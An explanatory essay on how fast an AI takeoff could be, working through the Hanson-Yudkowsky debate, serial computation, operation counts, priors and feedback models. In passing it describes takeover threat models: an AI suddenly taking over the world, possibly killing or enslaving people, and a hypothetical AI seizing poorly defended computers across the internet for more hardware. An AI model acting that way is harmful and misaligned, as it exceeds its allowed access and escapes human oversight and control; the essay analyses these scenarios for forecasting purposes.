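# Serial computation and the speed of an AI takeoff

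## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of its length differ widely, mainly because an AI might be able to do AI research. Such an AI could improve its own design, and the improved version could then find further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea and called it an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "FOOM" to mean a very fast takeoff driven by such self-improvement.

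The length of the takeoff matters because it determines how much time everyone else has to respond. Governments and rival developers could notice the system, test it, copy it or shut it down if they had several years, but they could do very little in a week.

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so nobody can measure one, but we can ask what it would consist of. Part of it would be computing, which happens at known speeds, and part would be waiting for things outside the computer, such as laboratory results or new chips. In 2008, Yudkowsky based an estimate on the computing part. He argued that a self-improving AI would probably need either fewer than 10^15 consecutive processor operations or more than 10^19, which he translated as less than a week or more than a century. To judge such an estimate, a reader needs to know how many steps must happen one after another, how long each step takes,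 and how much time waiting adds.

### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky made that argument in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the collected posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky expected a fast and local rise, meaning that a single AI would pull far ahead of everything else, mostly through its own internal work. Human scientists have improved their tools and methods for centuries, but they could not redesign their own brains. An AI that understood AI theory could redesign the equivalent part of itself. He also thought that AI systems with different designs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, so improvements would tend to stay inside the system that made them.

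Hanson expected the growth to spread over the whole economy. He pictured many developers who follow common standards, share content and sell to real customers, and AI systems that improve mostly by accumulating knowledge. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the others. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be more than 10%.

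Hanson thought that historical trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, at some time in the next century, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster than before. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his position as a gradual affair, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. That description is fair about how widely the growth would spread, but less accurate about its pace. These are separate questions, and counting operations bears only on pace.

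Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of".

The two also disagreed about whether more workers can substitute for faster ones. Yudkowsky wrote that a team of a hundred researchers with a century to work can do things that a team a hundred times larger cannot do in a single year, although both total 10,000 researcher-years. He complained that Hanson's models contained many cheap minds and no fast ones. Hanson replied that he had discussed communities of faster minds, and added that research laboratories, such as those of the chipmaker Intel, willingly give up some speed in exchange for lower salaries or more experience. His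 example shows that employers value other things besides speed, but not that more workers can always replace faster ones, which depends on how the work is structured.

### Serial and parallel work

Work is parallel when its parts do not depend on one another, so several workers can do them at the same time. It is serial when each part needs the result of the previous one. In computing, a serial operation is a step that cannot start until the previous step has finished.

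Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, in which a player fills a grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and subgrid. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be worked out independently, so a group of friends will finish sooner than one person. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the extra friends mostly wait. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total effort as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the batch.

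The friends could still each assume a different digit for the first blank and work from that guess. This needs up to nine people for one blank, 81 for two and about 3.5 billion for ten. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that extra width can often replace depth, but the width needed grows exponentially and soon becomes impractical. They also limit their claim in two ways that matter for a takeoff. A problem may be serial in general while most of the cases that come up in practice have a parallel solution, and an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough.

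Cryptography offers a computing example with real timings. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. They considered using a short key that the solver would find by trying every possibility, but this fails because N computers can divide the keys among them and finish N times faster. They wanted a task that two computers could not finish in half the time, just as two women cannot have a baby in four and a half months.

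Their solution was repeated squaring. The puzzle-maker multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get a number n. The solver starts from a small number such as 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. With the toy value n = 253, the chain begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236. (The 3 is the remainder when 16 squared, or 256, is divided by 253.) The solver needs the 9 to get the 81 and the 81 to get the 236, so a faster computer helps but splitting the work among a thousand computers does not.

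In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this type that required roughly 80 trillion squarings and was meant to take 35 years to solve. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) records two solutions, both from spring 2019. Bernard Fabrot took three years and three months on a home-computer processor, while a team led by Simon Peffers took two months. The team combined a new squaring algorithm with an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a single task, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

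Both solvers performed the same 80 trillion squarings. Each squaring took about 1.3 microseconds on average for Fabrot and about 0.065 microseconds for the Peffers team. The whole twentyfold gain came from making each squaring faster. The job would still have taken two months if the team had bought a million copies of its chip.

### Clock speed, latency and throughput

Three measures of computer speed are easy to confuse. Clock speed is the number of basic cycles a processor runs each second. A 2 GHz processor runs two billion cycles per second, so each cycle lasts half a billionth of a second. Latency is the time from the start of one step to the moment the next step can use its result. Throughput is the total work done per second by all processors together.

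A high clock speed does not guarantee low latency, because a step may take many cycles. Each of Fabrot's squarings, on numbers hundreds of digits long, took several thousand cycles.

Even inside one processor, throughput can be higher than latency alone would suggest. The programmers' reference *instruction tables* lists how soon a chip can begin another instruction of the same type if that instruction isn't waiting for an earlier result. In one of its examples, a new multiplication can start two cycles after the previous one starts. Suppose that each multiplication takes five cycles to finish. A hundred independent multiplications then overlap, and the last one finishes after 203 cycles. If each multiplication needs the previous answer, they can't overlap, and all hundred take 500 cycles.

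With 999 more processors of the same type, the independent multiplications can all run at once and finish in five cycles. The dependent ones still take 500 cycles, because only one of them is ready to run at any moment and the other 999 processors are idle. Most real jobs mix both types of work, and Amdahl's law gives the most that extra processors can speed them up.

Present-day language models also generate text serially. As *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains, an ordinary model produces one token (a unit of text, about a short word), then takes the whole text so far as input to produce the next. An operator with enough hardware can achieve enormous throughput by running a million conversations in parallel, but within each conversation the model still produces tokens one at a time.

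### Putting the quantities together

The duration of a takeoff can be laid out as

T = D × t + W

where:

- T is the duration of the takeoff
- D is the serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another to reach the result, however many processors are available
- t is the latency per step, averaged over the takeoff if it changes along the way
- W is the waiting time, spent on things that do not run at processor speed, such as laboratory work or building chips. Only waiting that does not overlap with the computing counts.

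This is a way of organising the problem, and its main use is to make an estimator state each quantity separately. It contains no theory of how intelligence grows, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky proposed it as a formula in 2008. D and t must refer to the same step. If someone counts D in tokens but multiplies by the length of a clock cycle, the answer will be far too small.

Suppose a project needs a million consecutive one-millisecond steps, plus one day of waiting for an experiment. The computing takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, so T is about one day and 17 minutes. The table varies the number and length of the steps but keeps the experiment at one day.

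| Serial depth D | Latency t | Computing time D × t | Waiting W | Duration T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | 1 day | 1 day 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 1 day | 1 day 1 second |
| 1 billion | 1 millisecond | 11.6 days | 1 day | 12.6 days |
| 1 billion | 1 microsecond | 17 minutes | 1 day | 1 day 17 minutes |

A thousandfold faster computer saves only 17 minutes out of a day in the first case, but more than 11 days in the third. The computation and the experiment take a day each when the computation has 86.4 million steps of one millisecond. With fewer steps, the experiment takes longer than the computation, so it is the better place to start shortening the project.

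T is slightly shorter if the computer can work while the experiment is running. If it can carry out half of its million steps in that time, 500 seconds of the day no longer count as waiting, and T falls by 500 seconds.

The relation omits the number of processors because D × t assumes there are always enough of them, though in practice there may not be. Suppose the project takes a trillion steps in total, its longest dependent chain is still a million steps, and only a thousand processors are available. Each processor must then run a billion steps, which at one millisecond per step takes 11.6 days instead of 17 minutes. The extra time comes from a shortage of throughput. D × t is therefore the shortest time the computing could take, and T is the shortest time for the whole takeoff.

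That bound is only a minimum. If a takeoff needs at least D steps and each takes at least t, it cannot finish sooner than D × t, but it may take longer or never finish. An office computer completes billions of cycles every second for years without becoming more intelligent, because it has no program that uses them for that purpose. A fast processor removes one reason for a takeoff to be slow, but others remain. An AI might still spend most of its steps on ideas that fail, or run out of improvements it can find.

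The bound is also only as accurate as the figures for D and t. Rivest's puzzle was solved 15 years early because the time per squaring fell much further than he had predicted. The depth was also less certain than it looked. Rivest and colleagues wrote that they knew of no obvious way to make repeated squaring highly parallel, but they did not prove that none exists. The 80 trillion steps are necessary only for a solver who does not know the two primes. Someone who knows them can shrink the exponent first and reach the same answer in a few thousand multiplications, if n is about 2,000 binary digits long. The puzzle-maker uses this shortcut to prepare the puzzle. An AI that found a better method for some piece of research would similarly shorten its own chain of steps, so an estimate of D based on today's methods may be too high.

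## Converting a week, two years and a century into operations

Converting a period into sequential operations means multiplying its length in seconds by a chosen clock speed and stating what the result counts. Yudkowsky chose 2 GHz. A week has 604,800 seconds, so at that speed it contains about 1.2 × 10^15 cycles.

To convert a period T into operations, we set the waiting time W to zero and the latency t to one cycle in T = D × t + W, then solve for the depth D. The result is the largest number of one-cycle steps that could run one after another in that period. It is not an estimate of how many steps a takeoff needs.

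| Period | Seconds | Cycles at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 86,400 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| One week | 604,800 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| One year | 3.2 × 10^7 | 6.3 × 10^16 |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| One century | 3.2 × 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^18 |

Yudkowsky gave rounded figures for the week and the century in a December 2008 blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He counted "sequential operations" rather than cycles. The two counts are equal only if the processor finishes one operation of the chain in every cycle.

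He did not convert two years in that post, so the two-year row is a calculation by the same method. The nearest published example is in *Antiprediction*, a wiki entry by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues about forecasts that sound bold but only rule out a small target. Their example of a small target is "one to three years", on a scale that runs from nanoseconds to centuries. They don't convert it to cycles, but at 2 GHz it would be 6.3 × 10^16 to 1.9 × 10^17.

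The exact clock speed makes little difference. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) gives a boosted clock of 1.41 GHz for the A100, an Nvidia AI chip. At that speed, a week contains 8.5 × 10^14 cycles and a century 4.4 × 10^18. At 4 GHz, the figures are 2.4 × 10^15 and 1.3 × 10^19. All four figures are within a factor of two or so of those in the table, a small difference given that a century is about 5,200 times as long as a week.

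### From operations back to time

The reverse conversion divides the number of cycles by the clock speed.

| Cycles | Time at 2 GHz |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.8 days |
| 10^16 | 58 days |
| 10^17 | 19 months |
| 10^18 | 16 years |
| 10^19 | 158 years |

Yudkowsky's two limits are round numbers that only roughly match a week and a century. The lower one is about a day short of a week, and the upper one is 58 years longer than a century. A 120-year takeoff would last "more than a century" but contain only 7.6 × 10^18 cycles, fewer than the upper limit of 10^19. Anyone who tests the claim closely should say whether they are using the cycle counts or the calendar periods.

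Each row of the table is ten times the one before, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The range from 10^15 to 10^19 cycles covers four tenfold increases, and its midpoint on that scale is 10^17 cycles, or 19 months. Two years is only slightly beyond that. On an ordinary scale, two years would be little more than 1% of the way from 5.8 days to 158 years.

Two years is therefore near the middle of the range that Yudkowsky expected the length of a takeoff to fall outside, if a logarithmic scale is the right one for judging probabilities.

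### The same periods in neuron steps

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Yudkowsky's 2008 post refers to "200Hz humans", meaning that a neuron can fire about 200 spikes per second. He used the same pair of speeds in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, where he listed running on a 2 GHz chip instead of 200 Hz neurons among the advantages of an AI.

The conversion is the same as before, but with 200 steps per second instead of two billion. The last column shows how long a 2 GHz processor takes to run the same number of cycles.

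| Period | Neuron steps at 200 Hz | Time for as many cycles at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.2 × 10^8 | 0.06 seconds |
| Two years | 1.3 × 10^10 | 6.3 seconds |
| One century | 6.3 × 10^11 | 5.3 minutes |

The processor's clock is ten million times faster than the neuron's firing rate. If one cycle did the work of one spike, the processor could run a century of neuron steps in about five minutes. At the neuron's speed, a chain of 10^15 steps would take about 158,000 years, and a chain of 10^19 would take about 1.6 billion years.

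The figure of 200 Hz is on the high side. Erdil gives a typical range of 1 to 100 Hz, and Yudkowsky later used about 100 Hz. At 100 Hz, a century of neuron steps takes the processor 2.6 minutes, and at 1 Hz it takes 1.6 seconds. The neuron table is much less certain than the processor table because neurons have no common clock speed that an engineer could look up, as a chip does.

A person also doesn't spend a century of neuron steps on one line of thought. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compared his views with those he had held sixteen years earlier, and guessed that about twenty days of consecutive thinking, or perhaps much less, separated the two. At 200 Hz, sixteen years contain about 10^11 neuron steps and twenty days contain 3.5 × 10^8, so by his guess about one step in 300 went to the thinking that changed his views. The guess was a passing remark in a footnote, but it illustrates how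 far the number of available steps can exceed the number of useful ones.

A ratio between two speeds also converts waiting times. At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky asked how long the 72 hours that a laboratory might need to make and deliver a protein would seem to an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. He answered "thousands upon thousands upon thousands of years". The figure is about 8,200 years, or 82,000 with the full ratio of ten million between his two clocks.

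### A week in Planck times

Yudkowsky's 2008 post also describes a week as 10^49 Planck intervals. A Planck interval, or Planck time, is about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, far shorter than anything a clock can measure. Physicists derive it from the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. A week is 604,800 seconds, or 1.1 × 10^49 Planck times, so his figure is correct. Two years are 1.2 × 10^51 Planck times and a century is 5.9 × 10^52.

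These are measures of duration, and no computer performs an operation in a Planck time. One cycle at 2 GHz lasts about 9 × 10^33 Planck times. Yudkowsky used the unit to argue that a week seems short only because people live at a certain speed. The universe is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times old, and he saw nothing special on that scale about the periods that matter to humans.

That is a fair warning against trusting the feeling that a week is too short, but the large number is not itself evidence. Although smaller units make every period sound longer, a century is still about 5,200 times as long as a week, whether measured in seconds, cycles or Planck times.

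### Events in a day, a year and a conversation

The guess about twenty days comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which treats time as an economic resource. In his account, time is valuable because events can happen one after another, so later inventions can build on earlier ones. He estimated that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 programmable events in sequence in a day, and about 10^16 in a year.

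At 2 GHz, a day contains 1.7 × 10^14 cycles, which is consistent with his daily figure of about 10^14. A year contains 6.3 × 10^16 cycles, which is closer to 10^17 than to his yearly figure of about 10^16. His yearly figure is also too low by his own daily figure, which gives 3.7 × 10^16 when multiplied by 365.

He may have dropped the leading digits, or he may have had in mind an event slower than a single cycle, since he did not state a clock speed. At 500 million events per second, or one event every four cycles at 2 GHz, a day contains 4.3 × 10^13 events and a year 1.6 × 10^16. Those round to 10^14 and 10^16, the figures he gave. The difference is less than a factor of ten, so it does not affect any argument that depends on a factor of 10,000. It shows why an estimate should state the clock speed and the unit being counted.

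Yudkowsky added that almost the same figures would apply to a processor from 2008, because serial speed had nearly stopped growing. His 2 GHz clock speed therefore did not go out of date the way a 2008 figure for total computing power would have.

For comparison, he imagined people talking without a break for 150,000 years, with one utterance every five seconds. This gives 9.5 × 10^11 utterances, which he wrote as about 10^12. A 2 GHz processor runs that many cycles in eight minutes. He also estimated that a person's line of descent since the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups first appeared, spans 10^8 to 10^11 generations. The processor runs 10^11 cycles in 50 seconds. It runs a million cycles in half a millisecond, but he wrote that a factory could not manage even a million manufacturing steps in sequence, because the product would take too long and cost too much.

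These comparisons support Yudkowsky's claim that computers allow much longer chains of events than human institutions do, but they are little help in judging what a chain of a given length can achieve. An utterance can contain a plan or a proof idea, whereas one multiplication is, as he acknowledged, a rather simple event. The counts are also small compared with the number of atoms in physical systems. A gram of hydrogen has about 6 × 10^23 atoms, and a processor that handled one atom per cycle would need more than nine million years to process them all.

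### Common mistakes

A chip's total operations per second can't be compared directly with a count of sequential operations, because the chip does many operations at once. The H100, a later Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second according to Erdil, but it does hundreds of thousands of them in every cycle. A commenter on the essay puts its clock at 1,755 MHz, slightly below Yudkowsky's 2 GHz, so a chain of 10^15 one-cycle steps, Yudkowsky's lower limit, would take it 6.6 days. Using the chip's total rate instead would wrongly suggest that it gets through this week's worth of steps in one second and reaches 10^19 in less than three hours.

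The brain shows the same difference between total and sequential work. Erdil cites an estimate that it does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, roughly as many as an H100. By clock speed, though, the chip is millions of times faster, so calling either one "faster" is unclear without saying which measure applies.

A core is a part of a processor that can run its own sequence of instructions, so adding cores doesn't speed up a single chain of steps, although people also count them as if it did. Six cores at 2 GHz get through 10^15 cycles in total in just under a day, but a single chain of 10^15 steps still takes 5.8 days. Yudkowsky refers to a "population" of 2 GHz cores in his 2008 post, but the size of the population doesn't affect the conversion.

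Finally, a week at 2 GHz contains far fewer thoughts than its 1.2 × 10^15 cycles, because a step can take many cycles and a thought presumably takes a great many steps. According to Erdil, accessing the A100's L1 cache, a small store of data close to the computing units, takes about 30 cycles. If every step in a chain took that long, 10^15 steps at 2 GHz would last 174 days instead of 5.8.

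## Does the count show that a takeoff lasts under a week or over a century?

The operation counts alone do not show that a takeoff is unlikely to last between a week and a century. Yudkowsky also needed the argument about probability that he gave in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* on 9 December 2008. Its conclusion depends mostly on the shortest and longest takeoffs one is willing to consider. With different limits, the probability that a takeoff lasts between a week and a century comes out at 6%, 15%, 40% or more.

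Yudkowsky had made a more modest use of the count a day earlier, in a reply to Hanson that their book includes. Hanson had summarised Yudkowsky's view as a guess that a single AI could take over the world "within a few weeks". Yudkowsky suggested that the claim would sound less shocking if the time were given as 10^15 sequential operations.

### The argument in four premises

1. People overrate the chance of familiar outcomes, so a forecast that merely rules one out can sound bold and still be safe.
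2. Nothing favours the time scales on which humans live.
3. The range from 10^15 to 10^19 operations is a narrow target, so an AI that "FOOMs at all" will probably need fewer operations or more.
4. If an AI needs more, a faster AI will overtake it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the premise about familiar outcomes with a news story about a new Australian lottery. A reporter asked a man in the street to estimate his odds of winning, and he answered "Fifty-fifty", because either he would win or he wouldn't. He had divided the probability equally between two descriptions instead of among all the possible combinations of balls. A lottery that draws six numbers from 45 has 8,145,060 combinations, and a ticket matches one of them. "You won't win" is therefore an antiprediction, and it needs no inside knowledge. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to aliens in television series, who tend to have two arms,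 two legs and five fingers on each hand. Predicting that real aliens won't look like humans rules out only a tiny part of the possible body plans.

He then argues that a takeoff lasting between a week and a century would be a coincidence, like a winning lottery ticket, because these human time scales cover only a short stretch of the logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe.

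A lottery machine mixes the balls so that every combination is equally likely, and anyone can check this against past draws. Takeoff lengths don't come from a process like that, and there are no past takeoffs to check, so giving them equal probabilities only expresses ignorance.

Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offered it as an example of how a forecast close to plain ignorance can sound startling. The same post lists three other reasons he expected a fast takeoff, which don't depend on the count and which he thought could each be enough: computers will do the research that improves computers, a small change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, and an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

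### Testing the narrow target

A log-uniform prior is a starting assumption that gives equal probability to each tenfold range. Under such a prior, the probability that a duration falls between a and b is

P = log₁₀(b/a) ÷ log₁₀(longest/shortest)

where "longest" and "shortest" are the ends of the whole scale. The formula divides the number of tenfold ranges in the target by the number on the scale.

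There are about 61 tenfold ranges from the Planck time to the age of the universe, and about 3.7 of them lie between a week and a century. If each range is equally likely, a takeoff has a 6% chance of lasting between a week and a century, an 80% chance of being shorter, and a 13% chance of being longer. On that assumption, Yudkowsky's claim looks likely to be true.

However, 34 of the 61 ranges cover durations shorter than one cycle of a 2 GHz processor. The prior therefore gives a 56% probability to a takeoff that ends before the processor completes one cycle, which is impossible for an AI that runs on such processors. Anyone who removes those durations must spread that 56% over the longer durations.

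The table repeats the calculation for four scales, using operation counts instead of calendar periods. The counts span exactly four tenfold ranges, so the middle figure in the first row is 7% rather than 6%.

| Shortest and longest takeoff considered | Tenfold ranges | Under 10^15 operations | 10^15 to 10^19 | Over 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to age of the universe | 61 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
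| One 2 GHz cycle to age of the universe | 27 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| 10^12 to 10^22 operations (8 minutes to 158,000 years) | 10 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 10^14 to 10^20 operations (14 hours to 1,600 years) | 6 | 17% | 67% | 17% |

The last two rows are illustrations, and nobody has shown that a takeoff must take at least eight minutes or 14 hours. But someone who thinks an AI would need hours to test a new version of itself has more reason to start from times like these than from the Planck time.

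The ends of the scale matter because the target always covers four tenfold ranges, so its probability is four divided by the number of ranges on the scale. It is more likely than not on any scale that contains it and has fewer than eight ranges. An estimator has to choose both ends, because equal shares for infinitely many ranges can't add up to 100%. Adding ten more ranges below the Planck time would make "less than a week" more probable without any new evidence about AI.

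The logarithmic scale, which gives equal probability to every tenfold range of durations, is itself a choice. If we instead gave equal probability to every second up to the age of the universe, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a century would be about seven in a billion. Most people who are unsure whether something takes hours or decades would find the logarithmic scale more sensible, but that is a judgement about the problem and doesn't follow from the count of operations.

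Large human projects provide a check on the prior. On the longest scale, it also implies a 6% chance that a project of unknown length lasts between a week and a century, yet nearly all large engineering projects fall in that range. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about three years to build an atomic bomb. The prior fails for such projects because people do the work, and we know roughly how fast people work. How well it predicts the length of a takeoff depends on how much of the takeoff runs at human speed.

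The narrower claim that the takeoff probably won't last between one and three years is easier to defend. That period covers only about half a tenfold range, so it gets 0.8%, 1.8%, 4.8% and 8% on the four scales, which makes the claim a fair antiprediction if we know nothing else. But the period from one to three days gets exactly the same probabilities, so a government can't use this kind of reasoning to decide which to prepare for.

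### Evidence for "under a week"

A commenter pointed out that only the full statement, "less than a week or more than a century", is an antiprediction. Anyone who then claims "less than a week" has picked one side and needs evidence for it. The table supports this objection, because "under a week" is much more probable than "over a century" only on the scale that includes impossibly short takeoffs. On the two shortest scales, they are equally probable.

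Another commenter, Phil, objected that Yudkowsky was answering a different question from the one his critics asked. The critics said that progress to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human time scale. Yudkowsky replied with reasons why improvement must eventually become much faster than that, which could be true even if the critics were right. Phil added elsewhere that humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and that even later the AI would depend on the human economy for its parts.

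Yudkowsky largely accepted the point about the early work. He expected human programmers to dominate progress until the AI understood AI theory well enough to redesign itself, and he expected "the real FOOM" only after that. So part of the disagreement is about when a takeoff begins. If ten years of human-paced progress were followed by a week of self-improvement, Yudkowsky's side would say the takeoff lasted a week, while the other side would say it lasted about ten years.

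The same problem affects comparisons with later estimates. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress. His median is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. At 2 GHz, that interval runs from 5 × 10^16 to 8 × 10^17 cycles, well inside the range that Yudkowsky considered unlikely. But Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. That period ends at about human ability, roughly where Yudkowsky's begins, so the forecast doesn't contradict a one-week FOOM afterwards. Davidson's forecast does depart far from the log-uniform prior, because it uses information about how AI research works. The prior gives the same interval a probability of only 12%, even on the scale with ten ranges.

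Hanson explained in a comment on the 2008 post that his probability of less than 1% referred to a single AI that suddenly improves itself and takes over the world in a hostile way, for instance by killing or enslaving everyone. He added that even a 1% risk would be serious. That outcome requires several things to happen together. To use made-up numbers, if the takeoff had a 20% chance of being sudden, a sudden takeoff had a 20% chance of staying within one AI, and such an AI had a 20% chance of being hostile, the combined chance would be 0.8%. Someone could therefore agree with Hanson's figure and still give a takeoff of under a week a fairly high probability.

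### The keyhole argument

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, from earlier that December, gave a separate reason to expect extremes, based on feedback instead of a prior. An investor who spends the interest from a bond gains the same amount every year, but the gains grow exponentially if the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds. An AI that improves its own design also reinvests its gains, and it may change the rate of return as well.

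He argued that such a loop should either peter out or "go FOOM", and that a gradual takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". He called this the soft takeoff keyhole. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects his statements on the subject, also quotes a comment where he restates the idea as "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole".

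The term "keyhole" comes from asteroid tracking, where it means a small region of space that an asteroid must pass through on one approach to hit the Earth on a later one. Yudkowsky had also written that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers. When Phil asked how he could then know that the soft takeoff keyhole was small, Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing where the asteroid Apophis will go. Astronomers can do this because the laws of motion determine the keyhole's size. A similar estimate for AI would require a theory of how improvements lead to further improvements.

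Economists often write such a theory as

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the overall speed, and r says how strongly present ability speeds up further growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the possible results. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is lower, growth is slower than exponential, and when it is higher, A reaches infinity after a finite time. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge", since r is very unlikely to be exactly 1. In this sense Yudkowsky was right that steady growth requires an exact value.

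But a takeoff requires only a finite increase in A. Suppose this increase is a thousandfold, from A = 1 to A = 1,000, and k is 1 per year.

| r | Long-run growth | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 61 years |
| 0.9 | Slower than exponential | 10 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| 1.1 | Infinite in finite time | 5 years |
| 2 | Infinite in finite time | 1 year |

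All five times are between a week and a century, although only one of the growth curves is exponential. The exact value of r matters far more in the very long run than over a thousandfold increase. If k is 1 per day instead, the five numbers stay the same but are in days, and three of the times are less than a week.

The time therefore depends heavily on k. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made this point about the exponential case, saying that the growth rate can take any value and that no special value separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky could answer that we know so little about k that its plausible values cover many tenfold ranges, only a few of which lead to a takeoff between a week and a century. That would repeat the log-uniform argument, and it would still be unsettled where the scale should end.

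The equation also leaves out how long each round of improvement in the feedback loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, A can't reach infinity in finite time, however much each round adds. If each round also increases A by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential.

An AI that gains 10% per round needs 73 rounds for a thousandfold increase. That takes about six years with monthly rounds, ten weeks with daily rounds and three days with hourly rounds. The fixed 10% is an assumption too, and a stronger AI might gain more in each round. If each round adds the square of the AI's current ability, that ability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, more than a thousandfold increase in four rounds. With monthly rounds, even this growth takes four months. A minimum time per round can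 therefore keep a takeoff from finishing within a week, though it doesn't guarantee steady growth.

Hanson used history to object to the keyhole argument. He argued that dozens of factors usually develop together and speed one another up, yet total growth is still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. An analyst who picks two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can easily calculate that growth will accelerate to infinity. Yudkowsky thought past trends were a poor guide because the people behind them could not redesign their own brains. Feedback has produced steady growth for long periods, which weakens the claim that steady growth requires a coincidence, but history contains no example of the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind.

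*Why AI may not foom* raises the related objection that intelligence may consist of many different modules that share the work fairly evenly. Suppose an AI has 20 modules that each take a twentieth of its time. If it makes 19 of them a thousand times faster, the whole system becomes less than 20 times faster, because the last module now takes nearly all the time. The AI would have to improve almost everything before the loop could accelerate much.

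Yudkowsky later pointed to the board game Go as evidence that AI passes through the human range quickly. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. While the outcome still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky wrote that a close match would surprise him most, because an AI is usually either much weaker or much stronger than a given person. AlphaGo won 4–1. By his account, AI was about as good as the best human Go players for a week in late January. The match suggests that the best human players occupy a narrow band of ability. It is weak evidence about the length of a takeoff, because human researchers were improving the program and because passing the best humans is only the start of a takeoff.

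### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If so, a sudden jump from a weak AI to an overwhelming one is unlikely.

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied this to self-improvement. AI gets gradually better at many tasks, including making further progress in AI without human help. At some point AI contributes as much to that progress as humans do, and progress is then about twice as fast as it would be with humans alone. If AI could have driven progress much faster than humans, he argued, it would have taken over the work earlier. Self-improvement would therefore start at roughly the pace of the human research it replaces.

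His rough estimate was that the efficiency of AI would double about once a year with humans alone doing the work, and about once every six months with AI doing most of it. Later doublings would come faster and faster. Six months contain about 3 × 10^16 cycles at 2 GHz, so the first six-month doubling alone would take 30 times as many cycles as Yudkowsky's lower limit.

Accelerating growth can still take years in total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that doubles their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so in this model speed becomes infinite after four years. Four years is near the middle of the range that Yudkowsky argues is unlikely, even though this growth is about as explosive as growth can be. After eight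 doublings less than a week remains, so someone who measures from that point will call it a takeoff of under a week.

Yudkowsky doubted that the handover would be so smooth. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans developed technology, so he suspected that ability rises sharply beyond some threshold. He also thought that an AI might suddenly acquire far more hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagined an AI that would need another fifty years to make its planned improvements on its existing hardware, but that then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He suggested that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster, which would cut the fifty years to five. To finish in a week, the AI would have to become about 2,600 times faster.

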